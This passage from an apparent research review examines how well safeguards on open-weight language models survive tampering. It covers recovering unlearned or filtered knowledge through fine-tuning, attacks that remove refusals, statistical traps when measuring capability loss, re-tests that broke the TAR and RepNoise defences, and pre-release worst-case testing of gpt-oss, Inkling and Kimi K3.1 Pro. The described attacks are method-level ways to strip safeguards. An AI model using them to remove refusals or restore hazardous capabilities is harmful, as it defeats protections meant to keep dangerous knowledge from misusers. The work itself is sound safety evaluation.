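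The computation needed to restore a removed capability depends on the skill and the group of proteins. In the largest model, restoring the ability to predict mutation effects took about a third as much computation as restoring the ability to predict sequences. The amount also differed several-fold between groups of viral proteins, and the highest figures come from the group that recovered most slowly. An attacker who wants only one skill or one group may therefore need much less computation than the highest figures.

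The attack did little damage elsewhere. In the model with 650 million weights, it raised the average loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral ones. In a further test of the largest model, the recovered version also responded to training on laboratory measurements almost exactly as the unfiltered one did.

Bigger models take more resources to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become a serious obstacle at much larger sizes. They trained only one model per setting, used one architecture, and did not count the effort of finding the data, though most protein data is public. Their tests also do not measure the ability to cause harm. The results are still evidence against relying on filtering alone for this kind of model.

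### Removing facts after training

A developer who discovers a dangerous skill in a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch to filter the skill out of its training data. Proud and Fram tested whether removing knowledge after training can substitute for filtering. They used models with 67 million to 8 billion weights and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities, the directors of invented films and the programming language Perl.

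In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusal. The trained model refused all 159 test questions. A much smaller model then suggested possible answers, and the defended model was asked whether each was right. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the defended model picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the undefended original.

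The 90.8% overstates the attacker's gain. Over all 159 questions, including those where the small model never gave the correct answer, the defended model was right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most frequent answer was right 85.2% of the time. The experiment shows that the defended model still had the knowledge, but anyone who wanted these facts could have asked the small model.

RMU produced the same split between sentence completion and yes-or-no judgement. In its deepest edits, the model ranked the true completion of a sentence first for only 47% to 60% of the facts. But when it had to judge each candidate with yes or no, it gave the true answer the highest probability every time. All 24 RMU settings also exceeded the limits on collateral damage, so these models had lost other abilities but could still identify the true answers.

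A third experiment used a defence meant to mislead attackers about which direction in the weights controls refusal. After an attack removed refusal, the models could name a film's director in at most 46% of cases, and in some versions almost never. They still picked the right director from four options in 94% to 99% of cases. Proud and Fram caution that the two tests used different films. They also kept only attacks that left recognition at 90% or higher, which partly explains the high recognition scores.

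Making refusal harder to remove helped only against the attack the defence was designed to resist. Training against refusal ablation preserved 89% to 99.9% of refusals under a limited search for ablation attacks, while ordinary refusal training preserved none. Under fine-tuning, all the models had lost most of their refusals by the first measurement, after eight updates.

### Removing a programming skill

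For Perl, the researchers had the model write four programs for each of 33 problems and ran each program to check whether it worked. They also tracked Python, Bash and general text against the limits described earlier (0.10 for each language and 0.05 nats for text).

In one run, RMU was applied to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. The share of working Perl programs started at 0.939 and declined slowly for more than 360 updates, then fell from 0.455 (60 of 132 programs) to 0.114 (15 of 132) in six updates. This leaves a developer very little time to stop after removing the skill but before damaging anything else.

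RepNoise, another unlearning method, removed Perl ability even faster, erasing much of what remained in a single update. At later checkpoints, the share of working Bash programs had fallen by 0.202 to 0.246, more than twice the limit. When Proud and Fram tried to stop RMU during training, three of five runs damaged Bash before they had removed enough Perl. The same happened in all five runs of a separate set that included Bash among the skills to preserve.

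The probabilities that the model gives to correct programs were not a reliable measure of how much coding ability it had lost. When the average log-probability had fallen by about 0.25 nats per token, the model had lost 76% to 93% of its ability to write working Perl with RepNoise, but only 8% to 15% with a third method, NPO. Other details of the runs differed, but the gap is large enough to rule out log-probability as a substitute for running the code.

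When the researchers edited a single layer, all five runs had a stopping point that met the Perl target and kept the neighbouring skills within their limits. Edits to more layers achieved this in at most two of five runs. But all five single-layer versions recovered at least half of the lost performance after fine-tuning on eight examples.

This result should be judged against the edit's target, which was to remove only about half of the model's Perl ability. If the share of working programs fell from 0.939 to 0.413, recovering half of the loss would bring it back to 0.676. The edit left much of the skill in place, and the attack then restored more of it. A developer who needs the skill gone would have to make a stronger edit, and stronger edits began to damage neighbouring skills.

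### Changes that vanish when the weights are saved

Developers often train with 32-bit numbers but publish the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits. Rounding to bf16 can erase any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. Near a weight of 0.0123, for example, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.000061 apart, so a change of less than half that distance disappears.

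Gentle unlearning consists largely of such changes. In two early Perl runs, the probability of correct programs fell 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved copies than during training. A developer who measures the removal before saving the model may therefore overestimate how much knowledge is missing from the copy that users receive.

Rounding can also erase an attacker's gains. After the gentlest attack with eight examples, the model lost 82% of its recovered Perl performance when the researchers tested it in 16-bit form (confidence interval 51% to 107%). Stronger attacks kept almost all of their gains, and an attacker can also run the modified model in 32-bit form, so Proud and Fram do not regard rounding as a defence.

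Counting the changes lost to rounding is not enough to predict how rounding affects the model's behavior. In eight models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes to individual weights, yet the number of compliant answers out of 200 changed by between −8 and +4. The only reliable check is to test the model at the precision at which people will run it.

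### Recovery or new learning

An attacked model may score well because the old knowledge survived or because the attack reintroduced it. Proud and Fram faced this ambiguity after erasing the stored representations of 140 names from a small model, which reduced its recall of related facts to 6%. Copying in representations from another model restored recall to 82%. But the same copying raised recall from 3% to 60% in a reference model trained without the relevant names, so much of the knowledge came from the other model.

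The distinction matters a great deal to a researcher comparing defences, but little to someone misusing the model, who regains the skill either way. In the small news experiment by Rosati and colleagues, a model that had never trained on the removed categories learned them in about 75 updates, while a model that had learned them before they were removed took an average of 252. Slow recovery is therefore poor evidence that a method has erased more knowledge.

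A failed attempt to recover removed knowledge can mislead too, because a badly damaged model may be unable to learn anything. Proud and Fram used a method called PISCES to remove knowledge of Harry Potter or Ireland from models, then checked for such damage by teaching the models invented facts. The edited models learned five of the eight facts and the original learned six, so the edited models could still learn. They also resisted recovery of the removed knowledge better than models edited with RMU.

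Even so, the researchers could not attribute the resistance to the method's main idea, which is to find the features that hold the knowledge and edit only those, because several models resisted recovery when the same edit was applied to randomly chosen features. Another method that first locates the knowledge lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged neighbouring facts. Proud and Fram did not attack those models because their attack had restored less than half of what RMU had removed, so its failure against a new defence would not have been evidence that the defence worked.

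## Sampling error, test settings and re-tests

Many of the conclusions so far depend on differences of a few percentage points. Differences that small can come from the choice of test questions, the scoring method, or luck in a single run of an attack.

### How far chance can move a score

A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If a model would get a share $p$ of all such questions right, its score on $n$ of them varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of

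$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of $p$. For the 560 MMLU-Pro questions that Hossain and colleagues use, a score of 45% has a standard error of 2.1 points, and their 10% limit allows a loss of 4.5 points. The TAR-defended Llama model scored 18%, which has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the limit allows a loss of only 1.8 points.

The loss is the difference between two scores, and both have sampling error. If the two models had answered separate sets of 560 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.0 points for scores near 45% and 2.3 points for scores near 18%. For the TAR model, the standard error would be larger than the permitted loss.

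Sampling error cannot explain the largest losses in the earlier sections. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most 5.5 points, but Young's ablated Gemma model lost 53 points.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If several questions concern the same passage, a model tends to get them all right or all wrong, and the sample is less informative than the same number of independent questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses a standard correction for this. If the 560 questions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error would rise from 2.1 points to 3.1. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that repeated answers to one question cause the same problem. Fafuła's 21,600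 stock predictions, for example, cover only 18 weeks of one market.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported.

### Comparing answers question by question

Researchers can reduce the sampling error by giving both models the same $n$ questions and comparing their answers to each one. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference in accuracy. If a share $p_d$ of the answers switch between right and wrong, and switches in each direction are equally common on average, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{p_d/n}$.

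*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares compressed models with their originals on the same questions, so the answers are paired. With accuracy around 50% and about 10% of answers switching between right and wrong, a researcher who ignores the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 and may dismiss a real loss as noise. The paper's test uses only the answers that switched. If the compressed model is no worse, each switch is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the researcher calculates how often a fair coin would give such a lopsided result. In the paper's experiments, the test could detect an accuracy loss as small as 0.3%.

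In an invented example with 560 questions, the released model gets 252 right (45%). The modified model gets 34 of those wrong but answers 20 that the released model missed, so its score is 238 (42.5%). The loss is 2.5 percentage points, or 5.6% of the original score. The last column gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the loss, which is the largest loss reasonably compatible with the data.

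| Analysis | Standard error of the loss | Chance of so large a loss if ability had not changed | Upper bound on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate scores | 3.0 points | 20% | 7.4 points |
| Question by question | 1.3 points | 4% | 4.7 points |

By the usual 5% standard, the paired analysis finds a significant drop and the unpaired one does not, although both use the same answers.

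Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in the answers, because a model that samples its output may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this error from the error due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, averaging over repeated answers reduces the paired standard error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

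### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

A researcher who compared only the two separate scores in the example could truthfully report no significant drop. But the data are also compatible with a loss of 7.4 points, or 16% of the original score. A small enough test will rarely show a significant drop, even in a badly damaged model.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows how often test results are inconclusive. In one set of 309 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the data established that the two scores were within 2 points of each other in 17.2% of cases and showed a significant difference in 6.1%. In 240 comparisons, the data established neither. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

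A researcher can use a non-inferiority test to support a claim that a removal preserved capability. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and checks whether the upper bound on the loss is below it. In the example, a 10% limit gives a margin of 4.5 points. The modified model passes TamperBench's rule because its measured loss of 2.5 points is well within the margin, but it narrowly fails the non-inferiority test because the upper bound is 4.7 points. With four times as many questions and the same rates of switching, the upper bound would be 3.6 points and the model would pass. The loss would then be highly statistically significant but still acceptably small.

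Failing the test does not show that removing the safeguards ruined the model. To claim that, a developer would need the lower bound on the loss to be above the margin, and in the example it is only 0.3 points. When the margin lies between the lower and upper bounds, the result is undecided, and a cautious developer should not treat it as evidence of safety.

A test of 560 questions is rarely large enough for the TAR model, which scores 18%. If 10% of the answers switched between right and wrong and the gains and losses cancelled exactly, a modified version would have the same score as the released one but would fail, because the upper bound would be 2.2 points and the margin is 1.8. With an unchanged score, it would pass only if fewer than about 38 answers switched.

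The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, p_d}{(m - d)^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $d$ is the true loss, both written as fractions. Singh uses this formula with $d = 0$. For MMLU-Pro, with a margin of 2 points and the share of switched answers typical of compressed models, it gives 827 questions, though that share comes from only five comparisons. Singh presents the result as the requirement for showing that a score has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin. For that two-sided claim, the formula gives a chance of only about 60%. It does give 80% for the one-sided test, which is the one that matters here. In the invented example, where the true loss might be 2.5 points, it gives about 1,500 questions.

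Researchers have to choose the margin for a non-inferiority test before they see the data. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies such a test to 542 programming tasks with a margin of 3 points, and discloses that the margin was chosen after seeing the data. For two model sizes the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A slightly wider margin would have reversed both results, so readers need to know when the researchers chose it.

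### Choosing the best of 40 trials

TamperBench tests up to 40 modified models and picks the most harmful one whose measured capability loss is within the limit. This favours models that passed by luck. Suppose the released model scores 45% and ten of 40 modified models have a true loss of 6.5 points, 2 points over the limit. If a fifth of the answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of each measured loss is about 1.9 points, so each of these ten models has a 15% chance of passing. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 80%. The true chance is lower because models tested on the same questions tend to have errors in the same direction.

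Harsher training often increases both harmfulness and capability loss, so a model wrongly judged to be within the limit may well be the most harmful one left. The benchmark would then count it as a capable harmful model, although its true capability loss is 14%.

A fresh set of questions corrects for luck in the selection. The researcher selects a model with the first set, then tests both it and the released model on questions not used in the selection. MMLU-Pro has 11,472 questions outside a sample of 560, enough to reduce the standard error of a score to about 0.5 points. Testing one model on all of them takes as much compute as testing about 20 trials on the small sample. If the chosen model fails, the researcher can try the next one, but after many such attempts the second set also becomes part of the selection.

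Picking the highest harmfulness score also inflates that score. If the model answers all 313 StrongREJECT requests in each trial, a score near 0.85 has a standard error of at most 0.02. The highest score from 40 equally harmful trials would then exceed their true score by at most about 0.04 on average. A bias of 0.04 would hardly affect the finding that every model in TamperBench reached at least 0.74, but it is larger than the 0.01 gap between CRL (0.87) and the undefended model (0.88).

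Unlike luck in testing, luck in training can give an attacker a lasting advantage, because the attacker can keep the model from the best run. Researchers should therefore look for the best result over many training runs, but confirm it on new questions.

### Settings that change the score

The same answers can get very different scores depending on the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text. When Singh changed this rule, a small model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. Someone who scored the released model with the lenient rule and the modified model with the strict one would see a relative drop of 59% even if the model had lost no capability.

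In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found that a judge model agreed with their automatic rule for reading answer letters 98.4% of the time across the other models they checked, so the choice between the two methods matters little for most models. But the remaining 1.6% is almost as large as the 1.8 points that the limit allows the TAR model. They also retested models defended with CTRL and T-Vaccine without the worked examples, which these models tended to copy. The models still scored only 7% to 8%, so the examples were not the main cause of the poor results.

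The harmfulness score also depends on the judge. A judge model following written instructions gave both the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the version defended with CRL an average harmfulness of 0.85 after malicious attacks. A smaller evaluator trained to imitate such scores gave averages of 0.76 for the undefended model and 0.70 for the CRL version, so CRL appeared to help a little.

The prompt template can hide knowledge. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of the TAR model on the WMDP biology questions. In the original format, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, the model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. It scored above 45% when the questions were put into its usual chat format and GPT-4o or people read the full written answers. The original test had overstated how much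 knowledge was missing. A later version of the model did not show this jump. Fafuła's outdated template could also have made a modified model look damaged.

Many recent models can either write out their reasoning first or answer directly, and a test that asks for a direct answer might miss damage like the losses that ablation caused in four reasoning models. Long reasoning also makes scores less stable. Even when a model is set to always choose its most likely word, small rounding errors can change a word, and everything written after it may then differ. Kübler and colleagues cite a finding that accuracy in reasoning models can shift by up to 9% after software or hardware changes that should make no difference. They object to using flips alone as a sign of damage because answers also flip when nobody has changed the model.

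A simple precaution is to test the released model twice under the conditions planned for the modified one. If the two runs differ by 3 points, a 3-point loss in the modified model is weak evidence of lost capability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check of this kind, in which the true difference is known to be zero.

A limit on output length can also create an apparent loss. Suppose both models get 60% of their finished answers right, but the modified one is wordier. It finishes 90% of its answers within the limit, while the released one finishes 98%. If unfinished answers count as wrong, the scores are 54.0% and 58.8%, a relative drop of 8.2%. A user with the weights can raise the limit, so researchers should report how many answers each model failed to finish. They should also use the same precision and question format for both models,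 given the effects Proud and Fram found.

### Re-tests of published defences

The work by Qi and colleagues, first posted in December 2024, is the best-known case of re-tests by other researchers changing published conclusions. Tamirisa and colleagues had concluded that TAR was the first method robust to a rigorous set of attacks, and claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 updates. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues re-tested the published models using only fine-tuning attacks and changed details of the evaluation.

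| Detail changed | Published result | Result of the re-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order of training examples, TAR | Two of three attacks failed and one raised biology accuracy to about 45% | All three attacks exceeded 60% in the best of five runs |
| Random order of training examples, RepNoise | The model stayed mostly harmless | In two of three settings, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model |
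| Standard training software instead of the original code, both defences | As above | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| A small change to the training schedule, TAR | Not tested | The attack recovered most of the lost accuracy much more reliably |
| Training data unrelated to the removed material, both defences | The methods remove or unlearn harmful information | Much of the missing ability returned |

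The change in random order is the most informative, because the original results were correct and fell within the range of the five new runs. The original RepNoise code always presented the examples in the same order, so rerunning it gave the same result and could not show how the attack would do with another order.

Sampling error cannot explain the rise in TAR's biology score. At 60% accuracy on nearly 1,300 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the attacks raised accuracy by far more than that. A model that scores 60% is also not just guessing, but the score alone does not show how well it kept its other abilities.

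Five runs are still few. If an attack fails in all five, its true success rate could be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten more runs would have a good chance of success.

The last row of the table bears on what "unlearning" means. If a model recovers a skill after training on data that does not contain it, the skill must still have been in the weights. For RepNoise, training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions. This is clearer evidence that the skill remained than recovery after training on the removed subject.

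Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used to build the defence and to attack it, so good results could partly reflect memorised questions. They therefore ran a further comparison with separate questions for each purpose.

Averages had also made TAR look stronger. Of the 28 attacks in its biology evaluation, 20 were variations of one kind of fine-tuning on one dataset. Only two used a lighter form of fine-tuning, and Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that both got past the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be only 32.5%. The defence would look successful, but an attacker needs only one of the two attacks that worked. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case and stating exactly which attacks a claim covers. They compare this with a rating for safes which certifies only that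 a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

The gap between claims and re-tests also appeared with other methods. In the review by Casper and colleagues, papers proposing defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning updates, while tests by other researchers put the best defences at only several hundred. The counts are not strictly comparable, because some attacks achieve more per update than others, but a tenfold or greater gap is too large to attribute to this without evidence. Developers of a defence also have less reason than outsiders to keep searching for an attack that breaks it.

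Re-tests that vary only the fine-tuning may still be too narrow. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built against fine-tuning can fail against attacks that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same for other models.

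## Developers' tests of modified models before release

A developer deciding whether to publish weights can assume that someone will remove the safeguards. The developer then needs to know how much harm the modified model could do, in absolute terms or compared with models that people can already get.

Let $D(m)$ be the score of model $m$ on dangerous tasks, $\theta$ the released model and $a(\theta)$ the version that results from attack $a$. The absolute question is whether $\max_a D(a(\theta))$ reaches some fixed level of danger. The marginal question concerns the difference

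$$\max_a D(a(\theta)) - \max_{j,\,a} D(a(\theta_j))$$

where the $\theta_j$ are other open-weight models. Neither question involves a quality loss function. The reference is now a fixed level or another model, so it doesn't matter how much an attack damages the released model, as long as the result is still dangerous.

Capability loss still matters in a release test because a general capability score shows whether the developer's simulated attack was good enough. The developer can only take the maximum over the attacks it has tried, so if those attacks are clumsy and damage the model, the release will look safer than it is. Attack benchmarks use capability loss differently, setting a limit on it to disqualify damaging attacks.

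### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

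The developers first trained a near-final version of the model to stop refusing requests. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on benchmarks such as the science test GPQA. The developers did not set a threshold for capability loss. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, so these modified models could end up more capable than the released one.

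The main comparison was with OpenAI o3, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. The biology tests used a version of o3 that does not refuse. The tests also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Content | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
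| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments, using unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

The third test shows why the released model is a poor reference here. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the modified model exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. The difference between their scores reflects both willingness to answer and knowledge, so testing only the released model would not have measured its knowledge.

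Wallace and colleagues also ran four tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. On average, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The paper concludes that the modified model remains below o3 on average, which fits the internal tests better than these external ones.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but stayed within the original model's margin of error and below o3's. Other methods of eliciting ability added no more than four points. The released model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. This indicates that the models lacked important skills, but the identical scores cannot be used to rank the models.

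### The cut-off in the gpt-oss study

The cut-off was "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Because this definition depends on a judgement about consequences rather than a test score, Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the modified gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below High too.

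This inference depends on the earlier judgement about o3 and on the choice of tests, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. It also doesn't establish how close gpt-oss came to the cut-off. A comparison with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent model, which the company was already treating as High in biology, could have shown this.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either the biological and chemical field or cybersecurity. OpenAI also examined whether the release would add to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models, and found that another such model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most biology evaluations. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

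For the marginal comparison, Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss but not its rivals, so they probably underestimated the second term in the formula and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. That errs on the side of caution. But the finding about "most evaluations" compares the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the other models as released, so it could miss a model that gains unusually much from fine-tuning.

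The attack may also have been too weak. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools basic, and that they did not try adding back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. They found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini after both had stopped refusing, although OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than the filtering in Deep Ignorance, so the two results do not conflict.

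### How the comparison set has aged

A marginal comparison goes out of date as other developers publish models. By July 2026, the newer open-weight models included Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October, Franzen expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to become the top open-weight model once its weights were released (*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026).

The change in cybersecurity is especially large. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that the open-weight Kimi model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The networks differ from those in the 2025 gpt-oss study, so the scores are not directly comparable, but an open-weight model can now carry out the kind of long attack that no model in that study completed without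 hints.

Attackers now have better alternatives to gpt-oss, so its marginal risk is smaller. Those alternatives also make it easier for a new release to pass a test of marginal risk. If each of ten successive releases were 3 points more capable than the best model before it, each could count as a small addition, but together they would raise the available capability by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

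### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in 2026. The company explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it based its decision mainly on whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input or easy customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use. Two models with equal test scores can differ in how easy their harmful abilities are to use.

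Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab tested versions of the model that it calls "refusal-suppressed variants" in the model card. It used them to estimate what Inkling could do in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks without its safeguards. The company also gave four outside organisations early access and ran a fine-tuning study to estimate worst-case capabilities. It concluded that Inkling posed no risk of material uplift beyond what was already available in open-weight models.

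It published no scores for the modified versions, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion or apply a different limit. It is also unknown whether suppressing refusals damaged the model. If so, the dangerous-capability scores would be too low, and the comparison with other models would make Inkling look safer than it is.

The general scores in the model card are for Inkling as released. It scored 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, where five other open-weight models scored between 86.7% and 91.1%, and 54.3% on a programming test where they scored between 46.4% and 62.1%. Inkling's general ability is therefore similar to that of the other models, but these results cannot replace the missing scores on dangerous tasks, because similarly capable models may differ in their knowledge of subjects such as pathogens.

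Thinking Machines Lab separated general and dangerous capability only in its tests. It leaves open whether a developer can separate them in the model by removing specialised knowledge and keeping general ability intact. One worry it raises is that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the developer had filtered from its training data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had found that the model's hacking ability grew as training scaled up, and traced this to security material in two stages of training. Before publishing the weights, it removed that material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

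Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test of whether a model can exploit recently disclosed software vulnerabilities. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%, a loss of 9.5 points, or 10.5% in relative terms. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%. The removal therefore erased about a sixth of the gain over K3.

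Maier does not give the number of tasks, which affects how far to trust the difference. All three percentages would fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17 and 7 solved. In that case, the model would have solved only two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be chance. The percentages would also fit a test of 200 tasks, where a loss of 19 tasks would be much harder to attribute to chance.

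The comparison covers two versions of the model before any attack, so it does not measure recovery after fine-tuning. AISI did not measure recovery either, because the released model refused none of AISI's cyber tasks and so testers had no need to modify it. If fine-tuning only undid the data removal, the score would return to about 90.5%. An attacker would gain little, since the model can already do most of the tasks.

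It is also unclear how much general ability the model lost through the removal. The launch post on Kimi's website reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This shows that the released model is strong, but measuring the loss would require the same score for the version trained without the removal. Maier compares versions with and without the removal only on exploits.

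Moonshot defended the release with a marginal argument. It did not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and considered K3.1 Pro to be behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. But a proprietary model is a poor reference if misusers cannot use its full abilities. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, as Martin notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). An attacker without access to Mythos gains a great deal from a downloadable model that performs equally well. The version of o3 without refusals is a poor marginal reference for the same reason, though it is still useful for the absolute question.

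### Official tests and guidance

Bengio and colleagues wrote their safety report with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They make no specific policy recommendations, so they set no threshold for capability loss. They describe most risk management as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are beginning to require some practices by law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

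In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI writes that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of feasible modifications, including fine-tuning. This general principle concerns which attacks to try, not how much capability the modified model must keep.

British and American government institutes also tested Kimi K3 directly and published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July 2026, before Moonshot released the model's weights. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. This comparison shows how far K3 was behind the frontier, but assessing the marginal risk of releasing its weights would also require scores for the best open-weight models of the time.

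### When the two questions disagree

If modifying K3.1 Pro lowered its score on Moonshot's exploit test by a fifth, to about 65%, the modified model would exceed a 10% limit on capability loss but still score almost twice as high as K3. If no other open-weight model came close to that score, the modified model would be the most dangerous one available.

An attacker might remove Inkling's refusals without any loss of capability. An attack benchmark would score this as a complete success, but the attacker might still gain almost nothing if an equally capable model that doesn't refuse is already free to download.

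A developer choosing between two safeguards for the same model still needs the percentage of capability lost, because it shows which safeguard makes an attacker give up more. But the score on dangerous tasks matters more for deciding whether to publish the model. The loss becomes important again if the developer argues that the model is safe to publish because tampering would ruin it. The developer then has to show that even the least damaging attack leaves the model below the chosen level of danger.
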